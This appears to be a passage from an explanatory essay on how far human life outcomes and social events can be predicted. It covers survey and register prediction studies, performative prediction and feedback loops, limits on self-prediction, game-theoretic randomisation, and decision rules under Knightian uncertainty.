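### Testing 484 outcomes

Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from how often teenagers ate breakfast to whether they had sold drugs. They used more than 15,000 features from the first nine years and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome on data from 2,121 families. They then tested the best model for each outcome on families not used to train or choose it.

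The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average. R² was much higher for some outcomes, including whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and body mass index (0.59), and household income (0.53). Most of these change slowly or follow a regular course, so earlier measurements help predict them.

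Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, which they defined as the winning model's R² minus that of a regression on a single feature. The median skill was 0.01, so thousands of models had produced little improvement over simple regressions. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. Skill was higher for height, where the winning model had an R² of 0.62 and the regression on one feature, the child's sex, had an R² of 0.33. But adding a second obvious predictor, the child's height at age nine relative to other children, raised the regression's R² to 0.62 as well.

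Some kinds of outcome were easier to predict than others. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. Scores that combined several survey answers reached 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because random quirks in individual answers partly cancel out. But R² varied widely within each of these groups.

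The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because all the families belonged to the same cohort and researchers measured their outcomes at about the same time. The models therefore didn't have to account for a changing world. But they had only 2,121 families to learn from, and a specialist working on one outcome might have built a better model.

### Low scores and useful decisions

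A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes when one is more common than the other. In the Challenge's training data, 23% of carers had taken part in job training, while 6% of families had faced eviction.

Suppose that half of the families in a city have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half have a 10% risk, so 6% face eviction overall. Predicting 6% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. A model that predicts every family's exact risk has an error of 0.0548, so its R² is only about 0.03. Yet a council that can afford to help half of the families would reach 83% of those who would otherwise be evicted if it used this model, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

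A model with low skill scores may therefore still be useful for deciding who should get help. But the scores do count against complex models, because the council gains little from using 15,000 features if a single one sorts families almost as well.

Some decisions depend only on averages, which are much easier to predict than individual lives. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* reports a gap of roughly three years in age at death between social groups, but a spread of more than 25 years within any one group. A pension fund with a million members can plan around the group averages, but they are of little use to a member deciding how fast to spend their savings.

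### Births in the Netherlands

If the American models did badly because they had too few families to learn from, a much larger dataset should help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that tested this. The 147 researchers who took part used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023.

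Some entries used a detailed survey of a small sample. Others used government registers covering the whole population, with records of income, education, jobs, housing and family ties, many of which went back to the mid-1990s. Sivak and colleagues scored entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and gives few false alarms.

| Data | People with known outcomes to learn from | Share of new parents found | Share of predicted births that happened | Best F1 |
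|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 987 | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Registers | about 4 million | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. When Sivak and colleagues matched the birth rates, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error. It did at least as well as the register model despite being trained on about one four-thousandth as many people.

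The survey's main advantage was that it had asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A simple model that used only this information scored 0.64, and 62% of the survey entries failed to beat it. When the researchers removed people's intentions from two of the better models, the other variables couldn't make up for the loss.

The register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's. Training it on more people raised its score, but it improved little beyond about 100,000 people. For people with data in both sources, adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68. Part of this gain came from new variables and part from the larger number of people used to train the register model.

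### Sequence models and language models

Most of the models so far treated a life as a row of variables and made little use of the order of events. Two Dutch entries were designed to use that order. One was a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, trained on life events in sequence. The other was a language model trained further on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the best register model, which combined many decision trees. But they date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about what the much stronger language models of late 2026 could do.

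In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with survey data. They turned each life event into a structured sentence and trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on 18 kinds of task, including prediction. They reasoned that long-running surveys follow too few people to train such a model from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about how lives tend to go. That could reduce errors caused by having too few cases. Cantrell and colleagues leave open how well newer methods would predict their 484 outcomes.

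Prediction of human behaviour, a related task, has clearly improved recently. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model specialised for this task. In the 25 domains covered by its prediction training, its average accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.43 for GPT-6 Sol, the best of the general models tested. In four domains absent from that training, its lead was smaller, at 0.39 against 0.37. Predicting behaviour also differs from predicting where someone will be in six years, because much of what happens to people isn't their own doing.

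### What the families said

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the Challenge's predictions had failed. They focused on school grades and deliberately chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted.

One of them, Charles, attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the term when the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead of studying. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from working downstairs, and his grades recovered.

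Charles's term in the basement came years after the last data the model could use. Lundberg and colleagues call this a consequential intervening event. They found two other sources of irreducible error, meaning error that even a better model could not remove. One was that the survey sometimes left out something important. For example, one girl did better than predicted after an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning during a difficult period. The other was that the survey recorded some facts only crudely. For another girl, who fought physically with her mother, the most negative answer available was that they were "not very close".

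The interviews don't show how much of the error each source caused. Families can usually find a reason for a bad term once they know about it, and other children may have gone through the same thing without their grades falling. Lundberg and colleagues partly guarded against this by having someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) reviews wider research that also points to unexpected events as a likely cause of unpredictability.

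The interviews also didn't identify a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The missing facts differed from child to child, so a survey would need a huge number of extra questions to capture them, and those questions would make it harder for a model to learn from the data. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from about 2,000 families. Surveying more families would reduce that problem, but the data still wouldn't include what happened to Charles.

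### Can anyone know the limit?

Yan and Rahal object to calling lives unpredictable on this kind of evidence. Poor scores, they argue, show the limit of particular features, measurements and methods, and never of prediction as such. They split the error of a prediction into four parts:

error = wrong model + badly measured outcomes + missing or badly measured features + chance

Better research can reduce every source of prediction error except chance. But a study measures only the total error, which doesn't show how much is due to chance. For example, an R² of 0.03 leaves 97% of the variation unexplained, and chance could account for most of that or very little.

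This dispute is partly about the word "irreducible", since Lundberg and colleagues also hold that the error they describe this way would shrink if the survey measured more. But they expect low predictability to be the norm for predictions of this kind from surveys, while Yan and Rahal wrote in 2025 that newer sources, such as administrative records and essays written by children, were beginning to allow high accuracy. The Dutch births study, which Yan and Rahal co-wrote, has since found only moderate accuracy with some of the richest administrative records in the world.

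Other researchers think the limit can be estimated. Xu and colleagues want to use such estimates to decide whether an algorithm is worth improving, and *As good as it gets?* proposes a method for estimating the best performance possible. The limit is straightforward to estimate when there are only a few features. If the only feature is whether a child's parents are married, a statistician can sort thousands of children into two groups and measure how much grades vary within each. No model that uses only this feature can predict the differences within a group.

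The method fails with 12,942 features. Even if every feature were a yes-or-no answer, the number of possible combinations would have 3,896 digits. No two families would match, so nobody could observe how much outcomes vary among identical families. Any estimate would depend on assumptions about how families with similar features compare, and it would still apply only to those 12,942 features.

Sivak and colleagues instead calculated a limit from the biology of reproduction. They simulated a population in which having a child depended only on age, partnership, the intention to have a child and chance. When a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed all depended on chance. For example, a couple must conceive within about 27 months to have a baby within three years. If they have a 5% chance of conceiving each month, the probability that they won't conceive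 in time is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, even if a forecaster knows everything else about them.

A model that used all three known causes scored an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 in the survey version of this simulation. The range reflects uncertainty about how many births result from failed contraception. The true limit could be higher, because genetic tests or data on people's environment might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. But the simulation also leaves out separations, job losses and changes of mind, which would make real births harder to predict and could lower the limit.

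Yan and Rahal are right that none of these studies sets a limit for every possible intelligence, but their argument gives no reason to expect that chance plays only a small role. Their argument also matters less to someone who has to decide now, because the best decision given the available information depends on what that person could know at the time, not on what researchers might measure in 50 years.

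### What a superintelligence could gain

The best survey model for births fell 0.24 short of a perfect F1 score. If the simulated limit is roughly right, between about 40% and 75% of that gap could be closed. A superintelligence might close some of it by analysing the same data better, but very different methods gave similar results, which suggests that better measurements would help more.

A superintelligence would probably be good at choosing what to measure. In the Dutch data, asking people about their plans helped prediction more than decades of records on millions of others. A superintelligence that could talk to everyone might notice the helpful neighbour or ask a better question than how close a girl feels to her mother. That would also mean close surveillance of private life, and people might refuse or lie. Some data would be out of reach in practice, such as the examples Sivak and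 colleagues mention of events inside cells and biological factors specific to each menstrual cycle.

More detail would also bring back the problem of too many features for too few people. Even a superintelligence couldn't collect data on more human lives than there are, so it would need a theory of which details matter and how they combine. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge about how lives unfold, and say it is unclear whether anyone ever will. A superintelligence might discover some of it, as physicists did for the wind in a cyclone. But even with a theory of how grades depend on supervision, it would still need to know where Charles was going to do his schoolwork to predict his grades.

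Events are harder to predict the further ahead they are. Yan and Rahal note that it's easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than their vote three elections from now. A forecast of Charles's grades made a week before the end of term could have used the fact that he was working in the basement. A forecast made when he was nine could at best have included the chance of something like that happening. A school deciding which nine-year-olds should get a tutor would have to rely on the early forecast.

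Some events have causes that exist years earlier, so better measurements could identify risks that now look like bad luck. A scan, for example, might show that a child's father has a failing heart years before he dies of it. A fatal car crash, by contrast, may depend on two drivers reaching a junction within the same second. A superintelligence could estimate how likely a family is to suffer such a crash over six years, but no measurement of the family at the start would show whether it will happen.

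## Predictions that change what they predict

Publishing or acting on a forecast about people can change what they do, and so change the outcome, whereas a forecast of frost has no effect on the frost. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's response moves the outcome towards it, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money until it does. It is self-defeating if their response moves the outcome away from it, as when a warning of a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere and leaves the road clear. The forecaster causes this kind of change, unlike changes such as a new law or a new supermarket.

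The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games* (Sakai, 2021) quotes the detective story Morgenstern used to illustrate this. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing London on a train to Dover when he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, at the station. Holmes expects Moriarty to take a faster train to Dover, so he gets off at a stop on the way. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and got off there too, a still cleverer Holmes would have foreseen that, and so on without end.

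### When a published forecast can come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarizes Grunberg and Modigliani's result with one equation:

p = R(P)

If P is the published forecast and R describes how people respond to it, the outcome is p = R(P). The forecast comes true if R(P) = P, in which case mathematicians call P a fixed point of R.

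Suppose a ministry forecasts the price of a tonne of potatoes, and farmers plant more when they expect a higher price. If they believe the forecast, the price in euros will be

R(P) = 300 − 0.5P

Without a forecast, the farmers would expect last year's price of €240, and the new price would be €180. But if the ministry publishes a forecast of €180, farmers plant less and the price is €210. If it publishes €200, the price is 300 − 100 = €200, and the forecast comes true.

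A graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting price on the vertical axis shows why such a number exists. The two are equal along the diagonal. A forecast of €0 leads to a price of €300, above the diagonal, and a forecast of €300 leads to a price of €150, below it. If the response is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, its line has to cross the diagonal somewhere in between. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to many variables. It requires only that the response is continuous and that the variables stay within bounds. Simon applied the same theorem to opinion polls that influence an election.

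The theorem alone isn't enough for the ministry to work out which number to publish. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If farmers give equal weight to the forecast and to last year's price, the forecast that comes true is €192 instead of €200. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

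There may also be no fixed point when an announcement can only be yes or no. Suppose the police must announce each morning whether a bridge will be jammed, and every driver believes them. If they announce a jam, everyone avoids the bridge and it stays clear. If they announce that it will be clear, everyone uses it and it jams. No intelligence could make a correct announcement here, even if it could predict what would follow each one.

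Announcing a probability helps only if drivers respond gradually. Perdomo gives an example in which the response jumps at 50%. The true chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but the forecaster can be right on average by tossing a coin each day to choose between 50% and a tiny amount more, since the true chances are then about 51% and 49%.

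Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always learn a randomized rule of this kind from experience, even when responses jump, as long as the way people respond stays the same. After n trials, the remaining error is of the order of 1/√n. This guarantee covers averages, including those within many groups of cases, but doesn't make the forecasts informative. In the example, the forecasts stay near 50%, and their expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible there. Forecasting 0% every day would lower the true chance to 1% and the expected squared error to 0.01.

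### Stable and optimal models

Machine-learning models raise the same problem when people act on their predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its current name and defined two goals for a model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. In symbols, if θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that follow from using it, then

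stable: θ* has the lowest error of any θ on D(θ*)

optimal: θ* on D(θ*) has the lowest error of any θ on D(θ)

The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues showed with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a lender with two equally large groups of customers. If the lender treats everyone alike, 60% of group A and 40% of group B miss a payment. But the lender charges customers more if it thinks they are risky, which makes them more likely to miss a payment. For every four percentage points that its forecast for a group is above or below 50%, the group's true rate rises or falls by one point. The figures for group A are below, and those for group B mirror them.

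| Forecast for group A | Share that misses a payment | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (ignores the effect of the forecast) | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 63.3% (stable) | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 70% (optimal) | 65% | 0.2300 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal one is five points too high but has a smaller expected squared error, because it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes individual customers easier to predict. The optimal forecast also causes more people in group A to miss payments. A lender that cares about its customers, or even about its profits, might not want the model with the smallest error.

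The lender can find the stable forecast by retraining. It starts with 60%, sees that 62.5% of group A missed a payment, forecasts 62.5% next time, sees 63.1%, and so on. Each round cuts the distance to the stable forecast to a quarter. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model's settings. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the error curve changes when the settings or the data change. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the error curve. When γ is high, the curve's lowest point is sharp and doesn't move far when the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's case, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.25, which gives the factor of a quarter.

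If the product is 1 or more, retraining can fail. Suppose the potato farmers respond more strongly, so that the price is 500 − 1.5P. A forecast of €200 would still come true. But a ministry that first forecasts €180 and then always forecasts last year's price will see prices of €230, €155 and €267.50, each further from €200 than the one before.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the potato example, forecasting the average of the last two years' prices is enough to make the swings die out. A ministry that knew how farmers would respond could solve 500 − 1.5P = P and publish €200 at once, without any rounds of retraining. A superintelligence could therefore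 gain a lot by working out how people respond to its forecasts, but it would need experiments or a good theory of their behaviour to do so.

Recent research has looked at how to measure a system's response to predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a navigation app whose predictions change the traffic. It bounds the app's future error using the number of drivers in the data and the share who changed route because of the predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test whether a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. A prediction can also change who is in the data. In a simulation in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), higher interest rates drive away mainly the safer borrowers, so the remaining customers are riskier on average, although no individual's risk has changed.

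### Feedback in systems people use

House prices provide one of the best measurements of the whole loop. The property website Zillow publishes estimated values for 104 million American homes and updates them using asking and sale prices, which the estimates may have influenced. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, studied homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Because homes with higher estimates might simply be better homes, the researchers used the sudden changes in estimates when Zillow revised its algorithm in 2019 to isolate the effect of the estimates.

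A 1% higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.733% on average. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate also raised the sale price by 0.081%. Errors in the estimates therefore affect the market, but in simulations they faded, mainly because each effect was smaller than the change that caused it. Averaging over similar homes also cancelled out some errors. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern after the United States declared a Covid emergency in March 2020. Prices rose in some neighbourhoods and fell in others, and the resulting gaps disappeared within months.

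Other systems, such as search engines, have a stronger influence on what they predict. A search engine's ranking is partly a prediction of what people will click on, and it also affects what they click on. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, asked more than 80 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. The experiment didn't measure how clicks affect later rankings.

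Using a financial model can also make it more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Traders who used the formula changed how they traded, and market prices moved closer to the prices it gave.

Good accuracy can therefore hide a prediction's influence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes medical models that harm patients yet stay accurate after doctors start using them. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die even with surgery. The surgeon doesn't operate, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct. Conversely, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it, so a useful warning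 may turn out to be wrong.

Even a perfect record of past predictions and outcomes may not show what would have happened under a different prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the effect of a risk score is hard even to define, because the score usually only informs a decision. A superintelligence that learned only from such records could make the surgeon's mistake. To avoid that, it would need to know why patients died, or see what happened when doctors ignored the model.

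### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Governments face the same loop when they base a policy on a pattern in past data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such patterns reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and that people will behave differently once it changes. This is known as the Lucas critique.

The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern depended on people expecting prices to stay fairly stable. Once workers and companies expected high inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and inflation no longer led employers to hire more people. In 1975, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%.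 The jump in oil prices in 1973–74 also contributed, so the case isn't a clean test of Lucas's argument.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control. In the 1970s the Bank of England tried to slow the growth of the money supply by penalizing banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, a scheme known as the corset. Banks responded by guaranteeing their customers' debts, which the customers could sell directly to investors. The borrowing continued, but much of it no longer appeared in the official measure of money. When the government abolished the corset in 1980, lending returned to the banks' books and that measure jumped.

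*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. The law applies when people pursue or evade a target, whereas a forecast can change a patient's outcome through the doctor's actions without the patient knowing that the forecast exists.

Neither argument rules out good policy. Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and the information they have, because these might stay the same when a policy changes. A superintelligence might do this much better than economists, and it might have foreseen what the banks would do. But people can invent responses that nobody has seen before, and they would have a strong reason to do so if a superintelligence kept setting targets.

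### Predicting oneself

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. If it worked out today what it will discover next year, it would already have made the discovery. He concluded that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on the growth of human knowledge.

This rules out predicting the content of one's own discoveries. It doesn't stop a predictor from estimating when it will solve a problem, or an outsider with more knowledge from predicting someone else's discoveries. A teacher who knows algebra can predict what her pupils will learn next year. A superintelligence could likewise predict some human discoveries because it had already made them, but it couldn't predict the content of its own later discoveries, which might also change society.

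In 2008 David Wolpert, who had also proved the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, published theorems about any device that answers questions about the world it is part of. The theorems hold whatever the laws of physics are and however much computing power the device has. He proved that every such device has some yes-or-no question it can't answer correctly. For example, a machine asked "Will your answer to this question be no?" is wrong if it answers yes, because its answer isn't no, and wrong if it answers no, because its answer is no.

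Another of Wolpert's theorems shows that two devices can't both predict each other's answers to every question if people can choose the questions for each device independently. Suppose device A is asked whether B will answer yes, and B is asked whether A will answer no. If both answer yes, A is right and B is wrong. If A answers yes and B answers no, B is right and A is wrong. The other two combinations also leave exactly one device wrong, so even two copies of Laplace's intellect couldn't both always predict each other correctly.

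The theorems don't show that such errors would be common or would affect any practical decision. They also allow one machine to predict another perfectly, as long as the second can't do the same in return. Two equal machines that tried to simulate each other fully would get stuck in the same endless chain as Holmes and Moriarty, because each simulation would have to contain another. A much more powerful machine could avoid this by completely simulating a weaker one, including the weaker machine's rough guesses about the stronger one.

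Telling people a prediction can still make it wrong. If a man has resolved to do the opposite of whatever a machine tells him he will do, any prediction it tells him will be wrong. But the machine could write down a correct prediction and keep it from him. To make its own decisions, a machine only has to compare what would happen after each action it could take, so it doesn't have to predict its choice first.

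### Predicting an opponent

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann returned to Holmes and Moriarty in their 1944 book on game theory. They assumed that Holmes could get off at Canterbury or go on to Dover, and that Moriarty would kill him if both chose the same place. From Dover, Holmes could escape to the Continent. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the values they gave each outcome for Moriarty:

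| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Whatever is good for Moriarty is equally bad for Holmes. If Holmes always makes the same choice, a clever Moriarty will foresee it and gain 100. Holmes does better by choosing at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* shows how to find the best odds. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability p, Moriarty gains 100p on average by going there, and −50p + 100(1 − p) by getting off at Canterbury. The two averages are equal when p is 0.4, and Moriarty then averages 40 wherever he gets off.

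By the same reasoning, Moriarty's best strategy is to go to Dover with probability 0.6. Holmes then has a 48% chance of dying. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London, but Carter objected that Holmes would end up either alive or dead. The 48% also depends on what Moriarty does. If Moriarty always got off at Canterbury, he would catch Holmes 60% of the time, but Holmes would escape to the Continent the other 40%, so Moriarty's average payoff would still be 40.

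A superintelligent Moriarty couldn't raise that average as long as Holmes chose at random and kept the result secret. The same limit applies to any predictor, including a superintelligence facing a rival superintelligence. But the choice has to be unpredictable, and people who try to choose randomly in their heads tend to follow patterns that a superintelligence could learn to exploit. Moriarty might also find a way to change the game. If he could station assassins at both Canterbury and Dover, choosing at random wouldn't help Holmes.

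## Knightian uncertainty and how to decide under it

Holmes could work out his best odds because he had a complete list of what he and Moriarty might do and what each result was worth. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a larger factory has no such list and no way to calculate the odds of success. The American economist Frank Knight thought this difference was important.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, compared three ways of arriving at a probability. A player can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but can count how many similar buildings burned in the past. A manufacturer making a business decision can do neither, because there aren't enough similar decisions to count, and has to rely on an estimate. Knight called the first two cases "risk" and the third "uncertainty",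 which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they include that cost in the price. If business owners knew the odds of everything else too, competition would push prices down to costs and profits would disappear. Knight concluded that profit comes from acting on estimates when nobody can insure against their being wrong.

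Knight conceded that measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty differ in degree, because no two buildings are exactly alike and no business decision is completely unique. He also conceded that for a single decision taken in isolation, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. Someone who has to bet on the colour of a ball, and knows only that the urn holds red and black ones, must act as if the chances were equal.

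The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. About these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." People have to act anyway, so they assume that the present will continue, that current prices reflect future prospects correctly and that the majority knows best. Because these conventions have so little basis, people can suddenly abandon them, and investment then collapses. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that Keynes saw measurable risk as the special case.

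### Missing odds, doubtful models and missing outcomes

Writers use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for different problems that call for different remedies. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses it roughly for "unknown unknowns", which include outcomes nobody has thought of.

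In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example of a choice in which people know every possible outcome but not all the odds. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player wins a prize for drawing a ball of a named colour. Many people prefer to draw from the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits these preferences, because preferring the known urn for red implies that the probability is below one half, while preferring it for black implies that it is above one half.

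Doubt about the model is harder to express as a range of odds. Suppose the bakery's formula predicts sales of 200 loaves, give or take 40. That margin reflects the usual scatter in sales, but not the chance that a supermarket will open across the road. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) argues that what a model leaves out doesn't widen its error bars, because it isn't in the calculation. The baker could average the predictions of several formulas, including one for a town with a new supermarket, but the average would still cover only the formulas the baker had thought of.

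Unawareness means that an outcome is missing from the list of possibilities. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They think the last kind is the main obstacle to estimating the risks of advanced AI. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate each scenario's probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. One official exercise described an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta, down to the street corner and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. Such exercises add to the list of imagined events, but they can't show how many are still missing.

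### Savage's small worlds

In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the standard theory of rational choice, a decider lists every possible state of the world and the consequence of each action in each state. Savage, an American statistician, showed that if the decider's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the decider chooses as if maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Utility measures how much the decider values an outcome.

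Savage illustrated this with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Only two states matter, a good egg and a rotten one.

Savage thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life this way, and thought even a game of chess was too complicated. He restricted the theory to "small worlds" like the cook's, which leave out almost everything, including whether the stove works. He also saw that a more detailed description of the same situation might lead to different probabilities. He thought a serious mismatch was unlikely, but had no practical test to rule one out.

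A superintelligence could handle much larger small worlds than a person can. It still couldn't list every state of the whole world, or even every combination of settings for 300 on/off switches.

### One choice under four rules

Suppose a decision-maker can list the outcomes but can't justify exact probabilities for them. Action A gains 10 if present economic conditions last and loses 20 if they break down. Action B gains 3 either way. The evidence shows only that the chance of a breakdown, q, lies between 0.05 and 0.35.

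*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) sets out the general mathematics for such cases. The decider has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single one. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest values that the set allows for it, here 0.05 and 0.35.

The expected value of A is

E(A) = 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

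It falls from 8.5 when q is 0.05 to −0.5 when q is 0.35. A and B have the same expected value when q is 7/30, or about 0.23. That is inside the range, so the evidence doesn't settle which action's expected value is higher.

*Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, judges each action a by its lowest expected value in the range:

maximize min E(a)

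Leonid Hurwicz had earlier proposed a weighted average of the lowest and highest values, where α is the weight on the lowest:

maximize α × min E(a) + (1 − α) × max E(a)

For A this comes to 8.5 − 9α, so Hurwicz's rule picks A if α is below about 0.61.

*Minimax regret* uses expected values to calculate each action's regret at every q, and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

minimize max [E(best action at q) − E(a)]

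Finally, a decider can give each possible q a weight and average the results. If all values between 0.05 and 0.35 get equal weight, the average q is 0.2 and A is worth 4.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | −0.5 | 3 | B |
| Hurwicz, with α = 0.5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 3.5 | 5.5 | A |
| Uniform average | 4 | 3 | A |

Each rule has awkward consequences, so counting the rules wouldn't settle the matter. Maxmin would choose a certain loss of 0.4 over A, although A's expected value might be as high as 8.5. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a program that follows this rule with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown, possibly hostile mechanism resets both before every round. The program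 always plays the second machine, even if the first keeps paying more often. This makes sense if an opponent might be setting a trap. But if nobody is, and the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the program gives up an average of 0.3 prizes every round.

Adding an option that minimax regret would never select can change which action it selects. Suppose action C gains 32 if conditions break down and loses 8 otherwise. At q = 0.35, C is worth 6, so A's largest regret rises from 3.5 to 6.5, while B's stays at 5.5. The rule now selects B. With only A and B available, it also selects B if the decider ignores the range for q and calculates regret from the final outcomes, because A can then turn out up to 23 worse than B, while B can turn out at most 7 worse than A.

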